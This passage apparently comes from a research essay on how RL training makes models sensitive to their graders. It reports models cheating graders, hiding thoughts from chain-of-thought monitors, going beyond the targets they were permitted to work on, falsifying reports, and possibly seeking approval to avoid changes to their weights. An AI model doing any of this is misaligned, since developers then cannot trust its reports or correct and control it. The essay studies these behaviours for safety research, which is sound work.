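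Training can also affect whether a model writes its thoughts down. If a grader penalizes certain thoughts, the model may learn to leave them out of its reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes OpenAI training runs in which graders could read the models' reasoning, and notes that Anthropic made the same mistake with several models, including Mythos. The review mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence that this did not make the reasoning less useful for monitoring. But a falling rate of metagaming is still ambiguous unless some other measurement falls too, because the model may only be writing down fewer of these thoughts.

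Forkast reports that OpenAI found more metagaming in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5. OpenAI also gave models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether they went beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement in conduct, but a model that stays within its limits because it expects a grader to check would also score 0%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that finding no failures in these tests does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

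### Comparing the results with earlier predictions

The models that learned to cheat support the prediction about grader errors. When the reward favored something other than the intended outcome, and the models could find it, they became more sensitive to the grader in general. The rise was 53 points in one model and 13 in the other. But models may become more sensitive to the grader even without errors they can exploit by cheating. In o3, the grader's advantage grew while successful cheating stayed rare, so reasoning about the grader may have helped even when the grader was right. It may also have helped the model satisfy a grader whose standards differed from the developers' intentions in less obvious ways.

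The o3 results fit the argument that training on many tasks strengthens a general tendency to work out what the grader wants, because a narrow habit wouldn't lead a model to change its quotation marks to suit a preference it had just learned about. They don't show that the variety of tasks caused this tendency, because all four checkpoints come from one training run and the later ones had simply trained for longer. The results also fit Turner's later acknowledgment that models can get thoughts about reward from pretraining.

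A closer parallel is with the classifiers that learned a core feature but hardly used it. When asked, the o3 checkpoints could state what users or the leadership preferred, but they rarely mentioned it while working. In classifiers, a small amount of training on examples that separated the core feature from the shortcut often corrected this. It may be harder to correct in a reward-seeking model. If developers begin to reward honesty, the model can earn full reward by concluding that graders now want honesty, without caring any more about honesty itself. The late checkpoint that had learned from documents that graders wanted honesty behaved honestly 91% of the time.

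These experiments can't test the prediction from underspecification that copies trained with different random seeds would end up with different goals. That would require several complete training runs of a model like o3, and Højmark and colleagues had only one. But the results do vary between situations. The gap grew clearly on some evaluations and hardly at all on others, and Anthropic found less grader awareness in deployment than in training. This fits a mixture of motives, each active in some contexts, better than a single goal that controls everything the model does.

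We also can't tell from this measure why a model wants the grader's approval. A model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks it to avoid further changes to its weights would both follow the grader in these tests, but they might behave very differently once no grader could affect them. Even when a model clearly follows the grader, in most of these experiments it was choosing between two parties' preferences about code. Only the tests with promises and falsified reports made it choose between reward and an outcome the developers cared about.
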